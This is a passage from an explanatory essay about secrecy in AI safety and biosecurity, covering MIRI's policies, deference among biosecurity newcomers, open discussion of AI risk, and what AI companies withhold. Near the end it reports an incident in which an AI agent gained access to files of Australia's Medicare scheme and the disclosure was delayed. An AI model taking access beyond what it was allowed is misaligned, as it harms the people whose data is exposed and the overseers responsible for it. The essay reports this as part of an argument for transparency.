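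A written policy deals with some of the complaints about MIRI. Employees can see what they have agreed to, and outsiders can criticise the rules without learning any secrets. If Taylor's colleagues had published the rule against asking about one another's work, someone might have suggested her alternative much sooner. But outsiders still can't tell whether the company follows its policy, or whether the work it hides is any good. A written rule also might not have helped Kwa's team, which knew the rule but couldn't decide which ideas it covered.

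### Deference in biosecurity

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum described a different distortion. Effective altruists who work on preventing engineered pandemics are often afraid to discuss the details, and experienced people disagree about which details are dangerous. The author argued that newcomers therefore learn to defer to senior people without understanding their reasons. Senior people also can't easily explain a newcomer's mistakes, because the explanation might be hazardous.

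A researcher quoted by the author said that some newcomers fixated on a "gospel" of a few approved ideas, especially protective equipment and ultraviolet light, while other promising defences got less attention. If so, secrecy had narrowed what people thought about as well as what they said.

The author showed how this can affect policy with the example of stockpiling powered respirators, which filter the air a person breathes. Buying them for 1 per cent of the world's population would cost

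80 million × $500 = $40 billion.

The stockpiled supplies last about five years, so maintaining the stockpile would cost roughly $8 billion a year before storage. To justify the expense, advocates would have to explain why a future pandemic might be far worse than past ones. If they consider the explanation too dangerous to publish, officials have to either trust them or refuse the funding. A professor sympathetic to the movement said they couldn't understand how its members expected to solve a problem without being able to discuss its nature.

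These are anecdotes, and the post gives another possible explanation. Nearly all the movement's efforts to recruit people into biosecurity depended on one funder, whose staff had little time to talk. Newcomers might defer to the people who control the money even if every fact about viruses were public. A grantmaker replied that her organisation could be more open without revealing anything hazardous, but that the time writing takes, concerns about publicity and relationships with donors held it back.

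The author contrasted all this with AI alignment, where people argued freely online. That comparison is some evidence that secrecy matters, since both groups belonged to the same movement and shared some donors. But biology also has more facts that an attacker could use directly, and experts who know those facts may deserve more deference.

### Can people discuss AI risk now?

By 2023, people were discussing the risk of extinction from AI far beyond LessWrong. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement saying that reducing it should be a global priority. *Time* published an article in which Yudkowsky demanded an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and for a week it was the most visited page on the magazine's website. Chuck Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking participants for their probability of doomsday.

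MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned towards public awareness and research on governance in 2023 (MIRI, 2024). Its new aim was an international agreement to stop progress towards AI more capable than people. MIRI said it generally considered candour a good default, and admitted that the public and politicians had been more receptive than it expected.

Secrecy may have made sense for a small group that hoped to solve the technical problem itself, since it mainly needed to convince its own members. But it seriously hinders a group that wants governments to act, as the advocates of respirators found. MIRI changed its strategy because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, so the change is not an admission that its secrecy had been a mistake.

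MIRI had mostly addressed technical audiences, and it might have discovered the public's interest sooner if it had talked to ordinary people. But the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made powerful AI much easier to imagine, so people might have ridiculed the same arguments in 2018.

People can now discuss AI risk openly, and perhaps always could. The ban on Roko's post, which has since ended, covered only one thought experiment on one website. Anyone who says the subject is forbidden today needs to specify which part is forbidden and who forbids it.

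### What AI companies keep to themselves

The most important secrets now belong to the companies that build AI. If a forum moderator removes an argument, people can repeat it elsewhere or think of it again, but outsiders can't work out for themselves how an unreleased model behaved in a company's tests.

MIRI's leaders had already asked companies to be more open about their plans. Writing on behalf of Yudkowsky and Soares in *A challenge for AGI organizations*, Bensinger praised OpenAI for publishing its approach to alignment and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with OpenAI's plan to use AI systems that are not fully aligned to help align others, but they could object to it only because OpenAI had published it. Asking companies for their plans is compatible with MIRI's secrecy about its own research, since a company can describe its strategy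 without revealing how to build a more powerful model.

In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued on LessWrong that companies should not train AGI in secret. He worried that a few people inside one company would have to judge whether the system was safe, without the help of most of the world's experts. Secrecy could also give those few people enormous power, because nobody outside would know what they were about to control.

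The first worry is easy to illustrate. Suppose a safety plan has a serious flaw, and each person who examines it has an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing. With ten insiders, the chance that somebody notices is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent.

With a hundred people, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is more than 99 per cent. Insiders may be better placed to find it, because they can experiment on the system. If each of the ten insiders had a 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one would find it would be 89 per cent. But colleagues who share the same training, employer and deadline will tend to miss the same things, so the true figure would be lower. Outside examiners are most useful when they see the problem differently.

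Publishing everything would let competitors copy an AI system and thieves misuse it. A middle course, as in biology, is for companies to publish their safety plans and test results and let trusted outsiders examine the parts that would be dangerous to release. The weakness of this approach is that the company usually chooses the outsiders.

Employees are another possible source of information. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies signed an open letter. So many public signatures are hard to reconcile with the idea that insiders can't speak at all. However, signing shows only what an employee supports, and someone can sign while keeping every confidential test result secret.

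Companies also decide when to report incidents. In August 2026, OpenAI learned that one of its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had gained access to files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, between ten days and almost six weeks later.

Waiting can be reasonable, since a company may need time to establish what its agent did and an early report could be wrong. But even in computer security, the owner of a faulty program hears about the fault before the public does, and in this case the delay was in telling the government whose files were involved. Unless Australian officials had found out some other way, they could not check the damage or protect the files during the delay.

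The delay also meant that, for those weeks, people trying to estimate how dangerous such agents are didn't know about an incident that should have made them more worried. Companies have an obvious reason to keep quiet about their failures, so other undisclosed incidents are probably also reasons for more worry, but outsiders don't know how many there are.
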